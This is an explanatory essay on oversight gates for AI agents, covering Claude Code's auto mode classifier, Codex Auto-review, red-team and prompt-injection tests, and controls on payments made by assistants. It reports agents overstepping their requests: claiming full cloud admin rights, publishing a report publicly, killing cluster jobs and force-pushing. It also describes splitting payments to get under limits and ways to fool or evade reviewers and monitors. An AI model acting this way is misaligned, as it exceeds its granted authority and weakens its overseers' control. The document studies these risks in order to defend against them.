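The classifier would stop about 17 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so most blocks would be mistakes even though the false positive rate is very low. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss one or two dangerous ones. The second stage therefore prevents about 800 false blocks but lets two more dangerous actions through. That seems a good trade for a coding agent working in a copy of a project, but it might not be for an agent that can release payments.

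The 17% is a rough figure because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, or two to six misses in the example. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes harm that nobody noticed, which a classifier may well miss too.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent attempted a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. The classifier identified the force-push as destructive but treated the user's words as permission for it. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic writes that it tried to fix this by changing the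 prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Better knowledge of dangerous commands probably won't eliminate this problem. People give vague instructions because they expect the other party to fill in the details, and an agent that asked about every detail would be useless. What "clean up" covers depends on what the user meant, but the classifier has only the user's words. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent is ambiguous or when Claude knows too little about its environment.

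Agents sometimes attempt actions that no reading of the request would cover. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control over the whole account. The classifier compared the role with the request and blocked it. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In a third, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic correctly reports these as successes for auto mode, but the billing case was also a failure of least privilege, since no classifier would have been needed if the agent's credential could not assign administrator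 roles.

### Testing the August results

In August, Anthropic gave several kinds of evidence that auto mode is at least as safe as manual approval. Some kinds are much stronger than others.

The tester study is the most direct comparison because the testers and auto mode judged the same commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and unlike the testers, it did no worse late in a session. Testers refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Having testers review the commands that auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

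That is a poor result for so much human attention, but it applies to commands that were obviously dangerous. In the most common serious miss in the March data, it was unclear whether the user wanted the command. Hired testers have no wishes of their own about the project, so the study could not measure the one advantage a real user has over any classifier, which is knowing what they want.

The evidence from real use is weaker than it looks. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that share their data. The model graded 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, and 2.4% of those in auto mode, as containing harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

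Flagged sessions are not a random sample, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were run or flagged in each mode. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the system flagged 1,000 in auto mode and 300 with manual approval. The published percentages would then mean 24 seriously harmful sessions in auto mode and 19 with manual approval. Auto mode could equally have a larger advantage than the published percentages show.

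Users also choose their mode. If developers follow Anthropic's advice to review changes to production systems themselves, manual sessions will involve more serious harm even if both gates work equally well, because a mistake in production does more damage than one in a private project. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode is better, though it doesn't suggest that auto mode is worse.

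Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested auto mode's classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then retested it, including on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On that set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on the unseen set makes it unlikely that Anthropic had merely patched the examples it was shown. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work. The March figure of 17% on real overeager actions is probably still more relevant there.

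### A test that says little about the classifier

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against Claude models in auto mode. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded, according to the August results.

The same models resisted nearly as well without auto mode. With every permission check turned off, attacks succeeded on average 0.09% of the time. If each of the three Claude models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent, and the difference between two and zero could easily be chance. The result is encouraging evidence of the models' own resistance to these particular attacks.

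The same test included a more informative comparison, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, ran with full access, and 5.83% of the time under Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. Full access also removes the barrier around the agent's workspace, so this large drop can't be attributed entirely to the reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures, and it may perform differently.

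Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, responded that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved prompt injection for Claude Code's users but wanted more independent confirmation. His response is fair because the test covered only 72 scenarios, however many times Anthropic repeated each one.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't access the network. Codex needs no approval to act within those limits. To do anything outside them, it must request approval, and Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of the user.

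*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this works with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280. The reviewer examined the other 720, each of which would have interrupted someone under manual approval. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

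The two companies disagree about what a reviewer should read. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, its reviewer gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. This reviewer could find out where "job abc123" came from, but it is also exposed to the persuasion and planted text that Anthropic's design keeps out. Nobody has compared the two approaches with the same agent and tasks, so Anthropic's finding that extra material made its classifier worse may not hold for OpenAI's reviewer.

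| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without model review | Reading, edits inside the project, actions the user's rules allow | Anything inside the sandbox |
| Reviewer reads the agent's explanations | No | Visible updates only |
| Reviewer reads tool results | No | Yes, the relevant ones |
| Hands back or stops after | 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

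Both systems take the user's wishes into account. OpenAI's *running codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough, so it has the same difficulty with vague consent. If the reviewer refuses an action, a Codex user can approve that exact action for a single retry. The reviewer then examines it again, taking the user's approval into account, and can still refuse if company policy doesn't allow user overrides.

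In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. It stopped 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.2% when the test also covered deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer rated many of the extra misses in the broader test as too minor to block, and the researchers often agreed.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample that users had already approved. OpenAI treats this as a measure of usability, meaning how rarely the reviewer gets in the way. But users approve nearly everything, including most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, so a few of the 0.9% that the reviewer refused may have been requests that users should have refused too.

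Trębacz and colleagues report that, in their own tests, people and programs misled the reviewer into approving actions it should have blocked. They also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its aims, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks its actions.

### Independent tests

Researchers outside the two companies have since found weaknesses in both systems. The most detailed study, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), argues that a reviewer who reads only the text of a command often cannot know what it will do.

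Programmers often run a short command that "cleans" a project by deleting files the computer can regenerate. Instructions stored in the project determine what the command deletes. The same command can remove temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another, so a reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which it will do.

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on two sets of coding tasks. The first had 682 ordinary requests that could lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. The second had 102 harmless-looking requests to run a tool that secretly destroyed a file. Each task in the second set also had a safe version, with the same request and command but a tool that did only what it should.

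| Share of tasks ending in harm | First set | Hidden harm |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code with a check on observed effects | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The last row shows Caper, the researchers' own system. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records which files the command changed and what it tried to send, and gives the reviewing model a short report. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state. On the hidden-harm tasks, Caper blocked 2.0% of the safe twins, compared with 3.9% for auto mode.

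The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, and the classifier ran on gpt-5.6-luna instead of an Anthropic model, so these figures do not describe the auto mode that Anthropic's customers use. The first row also comes from a different agent program, so it is only a rough baseline. The comparison between the last two rows is sound because both used Claude Code with the same pair of models. The reviewing model did far better once it could see what a command had done, which suggests that much of its weakness came from the information it was given. When Wu and colleagues had a reviewer work from the conversation alone, it reduced the harm but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

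Trying an action in a copy first works only if its effects stay inside that copy. Wu and colleagues turned off the network because restoring a copy cannot bring back data that has already left. An email or payment order cannot be tested this way, but software can show the reviewer the exact message or order before it is sent.

The exemption for edits inside the project is another gap. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April with requests that left the target or the permitted scope unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that 93 of the 253 actions that changed something (36.8%) were file edits that never reached the classifier, so every unsafe one counted as a miss. Version control may let a developer undo such an edit later, but only if someone notices it, and by then the agent may have built several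 hours of work on it.

Wu and colleagues did not test Codex, because most of the harm in their tasks would happen inside Codex's sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't apply. *Lessons From Red-teaming Auto-review, OpenAI's Blocking Monitor* (monika_j and Occhipinti, October 2026) describes 11 ways a misaligned agent could defeat Codex's protections. OpenAI has since fixed several of them.

### From code to other work

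On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get notice before the change reached their accounts. Auto mode had already spread further in Claude Code, where the November edition of the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Unattended runs and a configuration for health data start with manual approval.

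The default now covers more uses than the published evidence does. Anthropic says it used what it learned from its tests to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but its August figures cover only Claude Code. Coding suits this kind of gate unusually well because version control can undo most bad edits and the project folder gives the classifier a natural boundary. Email has no similar boundary, since nearly every message goes to somebody else.

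If a user types "reply to Ana that Thursday works", a classifier can easily check the call against the recipient and content the user named. "Sort out Thursday with Ana" is harder to check because it might cover a reply, a new calendar entry or the cancellation of a meeting with forty guests, and a classifier that interprets consent too broadly could allow all of them. The false billing address would also be difficult for a classifier that receives no tool results, because its input would include the address on the outgoing invoice but not the stranger's email that supplied it.

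Some of Anthropic's showcase customers do not leave communication entirely to auto mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineering manager at Garner Health, where all 550 employees have Claude Code, describes setting auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks each comment that Claude drafts on a colleague's pull request. A cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies every call by hand.

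### Should a model stand in for the person?

The best argument for auto mode is that an automatic gate people leave running can prevent more harm than a better one they disable. Few people read every confirmation prompt with care, and many switch the prompts off. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted attacks in coding tasks for six coding agents, all running on GLM-5.2. The attacks succeeded 29.2% of the time with confirmations on and 95.6% of the time when the agents skipped them. The agents also completed more of their legitimate work without confirmations, which helps explain why people turn them off.

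A classifier also reviews the four-hundredth command as thoroughly as the first, and it can interpret long shell commands that many users can't. If it takes over those decisions, people may have more attention for the few that remain.

But the average user is a low standard. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully. A default also applies to careful users, and some will assume the company's choice is safer for them.

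Errors also spread differently with a classifier. When a tired user approves a bad command, another user may still refuse a similar one. Because all users share one classifier, a kind of request that it misjudges will get through wherever it comes up, and an attacker can practise against the classifier in private. Anthropic can correct the fault for everyone at once, as it did after Apollo's tests, but only once somebody finds it.

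A capable model may also be unreliable at checking another model's work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models review 2,180 pieces of code, made up of pairs with one correct and one wrong version for the same request. Seven reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong versions. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The study scored each model by adding the share of wrong versions it rejected to the share of correct versions it accepted and subtracting one, so guessing scores 0 and perfect review scores 1. No model scored above 0.15. These results don't contradict the 89%, because judging whether code does what someone needed is harder than spotting a command that deletes a database. But they resemble the cases in which auto mode fails, where the reviewer can see the action but has to work out what the user wanted.

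The user is better placed than any classifier to answer that question, at least when the request is short and in ordinary language. This favours dividing the work between them. The classifier can handle frequent technical actions, which people review badly, while fixed rules send the rare and serious ones to a person. Claude Code already allows this, because rules that always require the user's approval take effect before the classifier. For the office assistant with 60 steps in a day, the 45 reading steps would run without review, the classifier would review the ten draft changes and four internal messages, and the user would be asked to approve only the email to the client.

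## Preparing payments and releasing them

A fixed rule should require a person's approval for serious actions such as payments. Finance departments had such a rule long before AI assistants. One employee prepares a payment and another releases it, so that a single mistake or dishonest employee isn't enough to send money wrongly. Banks call this maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle. It suits AI assistants well because the assistant can prepare payments, which is mostly tedious matching and copying, and leave their release to a person, since releasing a payment takes only a moment and can be hard to reverse.

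The division works only if the preparer has no way to release payments. An assistant that logs in with the finance manager's password holds both roles, whatever the firm's policy says. Two-signature rules may also not apply online. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), effective in May, waived them for electronic transfers, so one representative could move money alone even if cheques on the same account needed two signatures. The bank did exclude such accounts from its bill-payment service. The agreement described two levels of access for other people, "View Only" and "View and Transact", but none for someone who only prepares payments.

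### A 4,800-euro invoice

Suppose a firm receives an invoice for €4,800 from Rowan, which supplies its office furniture. The payment goes through five steps:

| Step | What happens | Can the assistant do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Payee set-up | Someone adds Rowan's name and bank account to the payee list | No, but it can pass on a request |
| Preparation | Someone matches the invoice to the order and the delivery, then enters the payee, amount and date | Yes |
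| Approval | The manager compares the prepared payment with the invoice | No, but it can collect the documents |
| Release | The manager authenticates to the bank, which sends the money | No, except perhaps for small sums |
| Reconciliation | Someone compares the bank statement with the firm's accounts | Yes, with read-only access |

Approval and release are often done with a single click, but larger firms may assign them to different people. Reconciliation is safe to automate, though preferably with a different assistant from the one that prepared the payment. An assistant that misreads €4,800 as €8,400 may misread the invoice the same way when it checks its own work, and miss the error.

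With this division, the assistant does most of the work but can't send any money. It can still influence where the money goes, how much is paid without review, and how carefully the manager checks the payments.

### Changing a supplier's bank details

Suppose an email arrives, apparently from Rowan, a supplier, announcing a new bank account. The assistant updates the payee list and prepares the payment. The manager sees the right supplier, the right amount and a genuine invoice. Only the account number is wrong, and few managers know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. Criminals have used this trick on human clerks for years.

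Choosing a payee and editing the payee list are separate permissions, and the assistant has only the first. A person confirms any change to Rowan's details by calling Rowan on a number the firm already had, since the number in the email may belong to the thief. The approval screen should also show when a payee's details last changed. The prepared payment should contain the account number itself rather than a link to Rowan's entry in the list, for the same reason that an approved email should keep the address the user saw.

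Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account before a customer authorises a euro transfer. The check should expose an account in a stranger's name, but a thief can open one under a name close to Rowan's, and a hurried customer can ignore the warning.

### Splitting a payment

To save the manager's time, the firm might let the assistant release payments of up to €1,000 to known suppliers. The assistant could then pay Rowan's €4,800 as five payments of €960. This can happen without anyone intending fraud, because an assistant that gets an error about the limit may split the payment just to finish its task.

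A cumulative cap stops this by counting earlier payments. Let *S* be the total that the assistant has released without approval in the past 30 days, including payments still on their way. A new payment of *x* euros goes out without approval only if

*x* ≤ 1,000 and *S* + *x* ≤ 2,000.

The first two payments of €960 pass, but the third would bring the total to €2,880, so it waits for the manager. The cap limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. It should cover all suppliers together, since otherwise the assistant could split the money among several of them.

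How much a payment cap limits spending depends on the period and the user IDs it covers. Under Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement* (2026), a customer can normally transfer up to $3,500 a day and $10,000 a week to other customers by account number. The weekly count restarts every Monday, so someone could send $10,000 between Friday and Sunday and another $10,000 by Wednesday, or $20,000 in six days. A $10,000 cap on any seven consecutive days would prevent this. The bank applies its limits to each user ID, so a firm that gives several assistants separate IDs would also need a cap on their combined total.

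Other limits do little to stop someone from splitting a large payment into smaller ones. Wells Fargo's May agreement allowed bill payments of up to $50,000 each from an ordinary checking account, with no general limit on their number, though the bank reserved the right to impose one. If a customer scheduled two payments of the same amount to the same payee for the same day, the bank sent only one. This guards against accidental duplicates, but payments of $2,399 and $2,401 would both go through.

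Under the European Union's rules on payment authentication, remote payments of up to €30 can skip the usual check, but only while their total since the last check stays within €100 or there have been no more than five of them.

### Filling the approval queue

An assistant can prepare 200 payments in a few minutes. If they all reach the manager shortly before the bank's cutoff, the manager will probably approve them with little more than a glance. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even without a deadline. The firm can limit how many payments can wait at once, but a busy month may produce 200 genuine invoices.

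Sampling uses the manager's attention better. The manager reviews every payment that is large or goes to a new or recently changed account, and then checks a random selection of the others against the original documents. If *k* of *N* payments are wrong and the manager checks *n*, the chance that at least one wrong payment is in the sample is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 200 payments and a sample of 20, this is 66% if ten payments are wrong but only 10% if one is. If the manager recognises only half of the wrong payments, the 10% becomes 5%. Sampling is therefore good at finding a fault that keeps recurring and poor at finding a single theft, which is why Rowan's €4,800 should get a full review of its own.

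Software outside the assistant should draw the sample after the assistant finishes preparing the batch. If the manager finds a wrong payment, the whole batch should wait until somebody knows the cause.

### Tying an approval to one payment

The manager's approval should cover only one payment. European Union law requires this for many electronic payments. Delegated Regulation 2018/389 sets the rules for strong customer authentication, in which a payer proves their identity in at least two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. Article 5 also requires dynamic linking, which means that the bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code stops working.

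If the manager approves €4,800 to Rowan's account, an assistant that obtains the code can't use it to send €5,800 or to pay someone else. But the code is tied to the details the manager saw, so if the payee list already contained a false account for Rowan, the code authorizes payment to that account.

The rule is looser for batches, where the code must be specific to the total and the payees. Suppose a batch contains €4,800 for Rowan and €200 for a cleaning company. If the two amounts were swapped, the total and the payees would stay the same, so a code that met only this minimum would still be valid. A bank can use a stricter code, and a firm that lets an assistant prepare batches should ask whether its bank does.

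The regulation also lets banks skip strong authentication for payments to payees on a customer's trusted list. Adding a payee to that list does require strong authentication, which is another reason not to let the assistant set up payees.

### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

A code for one exact payment requires the payer to be present to approve it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, also covers purchases that an assistant makes while the user is away. It relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the assistant may buy the goods, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that the assistant may pay for them.

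The mandates pass between five roles, and one company can play several of them. The shopping agent is the assistant. The merchant sells the goods, and its payment processor collects the money. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's card or account details. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and signs. It must not use a language model, and every check of a mandate must run in ordinary, predictable code. AP2 requires both because it treats any assistant in the chain as a potential attacker.

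If the user is present, the merchant sends the assistant a signed checkout listing the goods and the price. The assistant fills in both mandates, and the user reads and signs them on the trusted surface. AP2 calls these closed mandates because they cover one specific purchase. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and gives the assistant a payment credential. The assistant sends the credential and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which checks the mandate before requesting payment. Both mandates contain a hash of the checkout, so they no longer match the checkout if anyone alters the goods or the price.

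AP2 notes that an ordinary web checkout is often enough when the user is present to approve the exact purchase. The protocol adds more when the user will be absent. The user signs open mandates in advance, which set limits on a purchase that the assistant has yet to find. Once it finds one, the assistant signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones.

| | Who signs the limits? | Who signs the purchase? | What do the verifiers check? |
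|---|---|---|---|
| User present | Nobody, as there are none | The user | That the purchase is the one the user signed |
| User absent | The user | The assistant | That the purchase is the one the assistant signed and fits the user's limits |

In both cases, the merchant verifies the checkout mandate. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate, as does the card network if one is involved. The payment processor must make sure the payment credential is valid for this particular checkout.

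### Two chairs for at most 300 euros

Suppose a user who is about to board a long flight wants two office chairs of a particular model and will pay at most €300 including delivery. The assistant drafts open mandates with those limits and an expiry time of Friday at 6 p.m., and the user signs them. The mandates also contain the assistant's public key. Using them requires a signature made with the matching private key, so a thief who copies only the mandates can't use them.

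On Wednesday, the assistant finds a shop that sells the two chairs for €285 with delivery. The shop signs the checkout, and the assistant signs the closed mandates. The purchase goes through only if all the signatures are valid, the hash matches the checkout, the goods are the right ones, the time is before the expiry, and

total ≤ €300.

The limits produce different results in other cases:

| What the assistant tries to buy | Result |
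|---|---|
| Two chairs for €285 on Wednesday | The purchase goes through |
| Two chairs for €315 | The credential provider refuses |
| One chair and a lamp for €285 | The merchant refuses |
| Two chairs for €285 on Saturday | The mandates have expired |
| Two chairs whose price rises from €285 to €295 after the assistant signs | The hash no longer matches, so the assistant has to sign again |

In this example, the price cap is in the payment mandate. AP2 requires the assistant to show each verifier only the limits it needs, so the shop doesn't have to learn the cap. That protects the user's money as well as their privacy, because a shop that knew the cap was €300 might charge €300.

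A dishonest assistant might try to use the same open mandates at a second shop and spend €570 in total. AP2 forbids the assistant from presenting the mandates again unless the first attempt was rejected. But this rule relies on the assistant to follow it, and the assistant is the one party that might cheat under AP2's assumptions. The credential provider can enforce the rule better because it sees every request for the user's payment details and can record which mandates the assistant has already used.

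### What a valid signature leaves open

The signatures prove that the purchase fits the limits, but not that the assistant chose well. The €285 purchase would pass every check even if another shop sold the same chairs for €240, or if text on the first shop's website had influenced the assistant. A lower cap would reduce the possible waste but might leave the user without chairs.

The signatures also don't prove that the limits match what the user wanted. The assistant writes the mandates, and AP2 doesn't specify how it should work out the user's wishes. If the user asked for "two decent office chairs" and the assistant wrote "two chairs, up to €300", folding chairs would meet those limits. The user can catch this on the trusted surface, but people often miss errors on confirmation screens.

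In some set-ups, the verifier relies on a list of trusted assistant providers instead of checking a credential that belongs to the user. The proof is then only as reliable as the provider's method of identifying its users.

### Visa's scheme for assistants

Card networks have their own schemes. Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, mainly to help merchants distinguish approved assistants from hostile bots. In that version, an assistant signs its requests to a merchant's website with a key that the merchant can look up. Each signature covers the site and the page, expires quickly, and includes a one-time code to prevent reuse. It also has a label showing whether the assistant is browsing or paying.

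| | AP2 | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To show that the user authorised a purchase | To show that a known assistant is visiting, and why |
| What the main signature covers | The goods, the price and the payee, or limits on them | The site, the page, the time and the purpose |
| Where spending limits apply | In the open mandates | Outside the signature, in controls on the card |

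The label lets merchants draw a similar line between preparing and releasing a payment. A shop could let any recognised assistant fill a basket but require a payment signature at checkout. The shop couldn't tell from the signature whether the user wanted two chairs or twenty. Visa handles spending limits in a related programme that gives assistants substitute card numbers and lets cardholders set conditions on their use. In principle, a shop could combine the two protocols, using Visa's to identify the assistant and AP2 to check the purchase.

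### What large US banks allow

Neither protocol helps when an assistant logs in to a bank with the customer's password. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab moved to stop this within a week in October 2026, announcing that outside assistants could not move customers' money. Authorised connectors can still read balances.

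*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) gives the banks' reasons for restricting AI agents. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is keeping its restriction until it has worked out who is liable for payments an AI authorises. JPMorgan Chase cited the risk of thousands of "rogue agents" and is building its own tools. Citigroup bars outside assistants from logging in or making transactions, but lets customers give some data-sharing services read-only access.

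The blocks are a response to existing activity. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks had detected assistants in customers' accounts, including some attempting transactions that violated the banks' policies. Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, names Meta's Muse among the assistants now entering consumer finance. Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS.

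The banks also have a financial motive. Albu notes that assistants could move idle cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. The security concerns may still be valid, but the banks have little reason to hurry, and customers who would gain from such transfers have a reason to object.

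In effect, the banks are replacing password sharing with scoped access, as OAuth did for other services. If an assistant still logs in with the customer's password, the bank may mistake it for the customer. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its websites require assistants to identify themselves, label their traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. The bank has to rely on detection to catch assistants that don't comply.

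EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a small Schwab trial that lets traders connect one AI model to the brokerage through the Model Context Protocol. Schwab controls the login, and the model can't move clients' funds.

With read-only access, an assistant can warn that an invoice is due and write out the payment details, but a person has to enter them at the bank. This is tedious, and will probably tempt some customers to share their bank passwords with the assistant anyway.

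### Singapore's checks before payment

On 3 July 2026, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework that proposes a way for assistants to move money under supervision. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is meant for agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments, submitting trades or approving credit applications.

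PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) describes four components. One confirms what an agent is and what it may do, another stores the rules that apply to it, a third checks each proposed action against those rules, and the last records every decision. The check has four possible outcomes, which for the furniture buyer might look like this:

| Outcome | Possible example |
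|---|---|
| The action runs automatically | A €40 phone bill to a known payee |
| It runs, with a flag for later review | A €900 payment, larger than usual for that supplier |
| It waits for a person | Rowan's invoice for €4,800 |
| The system refuses it | A payment to an account that nobody has verified |

Releasing a payment and flagging it for later review is suitable only for amounts that the firm can afford to lose, because the money may be gone by the time someone reviews it. The arrangement also depends on the agent being unable to change the stored rules, for the same reason that an assistant shouldn't edit the payee list.

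SAFR isn't binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) will require later. On 5 August, MAS confirmed to Singapore's parliament that its broader guidelines on AI risk, which it was still finalising, would cover AI agents.

JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa were among the eight companies that helped develop the SAFR framework. JPMorgan Chase's ban on outside assistants in the United States is compatible with SAFR, which concerns how an institution can authorise agents, because the bank doesn't yet authorise outside ones.

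### Who pays when an assistant exceeds its instructions

If an American customer gives an assistant a bank login and tells it to spend no more than $300 on chairs, but it spends $450, the customer bears the loss under JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), last updated in March. The bank treats an assistant's instructions as the customer's own, has no duty to investigate whether the assistant had authority, and holds the customer responsible if the assistant "exceeds the authority you gave it". The customer must also monitor the assistant and keep proof of withdrawing its permission. The agreement lets the bank shut assistants out without notice, and the bank was using that right by October.

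Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) describes softer terms, which took effect on 24 November. Requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and the bank reserves the right to block certain tools. Bank of America's October agreement has an older rule about sharing a login with another person. The customer is responsible for everything that person does with it, even beyond what the customer allowed, until the customer tells the bank to stop.

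Contracts can't remove the protections federal law gives consumers. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer if they report it in time. But a transfer generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the login to the person who made it. Lawmakers wrote that rule with people in mind, and it isn't clear how it applies to software that misinterprets its instructions. According to Albu, officials think the law may need clarifying here. Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts, so a firm whose assistant overpays Rowan depends largely on its contract with the bank.

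Credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an assistant's purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), which covers a discussion at a banking conference in November. American law lets credit card holders contest a charge for goods that were not as agreed, while protection for debit cards depends mostly on whether the payment was authorised. A credit card is clearly better if the chairs arrive broken, but neither set of rules fits well if the chairs are exactly what the assistant ordered, at a price the customer had ruled out.

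At the same conference, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. There is a good case for this, since the provider can fix the fault for all its users, while a customer can do little beyond watching the account. Liability would also give providers a reason to build in spending limits. But someone would have to establish what the instructions were, and a bank usually sees only what the assistant spent.

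AP2's signed mandates and receipts could supply that evidence, because they record what the user authorised, what the merchant offered and what the assistant bought. AP2 itself leaves the handling of disputes to others. If the user had signed a limit of $300, the credential provider should have refused the $450 payment, and if it didn't, the records would show whose check failed. The records would help much less if the user had typed "get me some decent chairs, nothing crazy" and then signed a mandate for $500 without reading it.

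## Flagging and blocking

Many assistants only judge what other people have done, and don't make payments or send messages themselves. They estimate whether a transfer is fraudulent, whether a post breaks a site's rules, or whether a piece of code contains a password. Their only output is a score, and the damage from a wrong score depends on what happens to the item next.

### The score and the power attached to it

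Suppose the firm that buys furniture from Rowan has a bank that uses an assistant to screen outgoing transfers, and the assistant gives the €4,800 payment a 5% chance of being fraudulent. The bank has to attach a consequence to that number. There are four common ones:

| Consequence | What happens to the payment | If the payment was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | It goes out | Nothing |
| Flag for review | It goes out, and someone looks at it afterwards | A reviewer loses a few minutes |
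| Hold | It waits until someone has looked at it | Rowan gets the money late |
| Block | It does not go out | The firm has to notice, complain and try again |

The bank may be able to switch the assistant from flagging payments to blocking them by changing one line in a settings file. The assistant would be as accurate as before, but its mistakes would now stop people's payments.

It makes sense to separate flagging from blocking. The assistant needs only a tool that writes a score and a reason to a queue, and ordinary software can decide whether to block the payment by comparing the score with the bank's limits. If a fraudster then hides an instruction in a payment reference, the worst result is a wrong score for that payment. If the assistant could also freeze accounts, the same instruction might affect other customers.

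A hold has the same effect as a block until the review is finished. A day's delay hardly matters for an office furniture purchase, but it matters a great deal for a house purchase that has to complete by noon, and it makes a post announcing tonight's demonstration useless. A hold also needs a rule for items that nobody reviews. If the rule is to reject them, a hold blocks every item that a reviewer doesn't approve.

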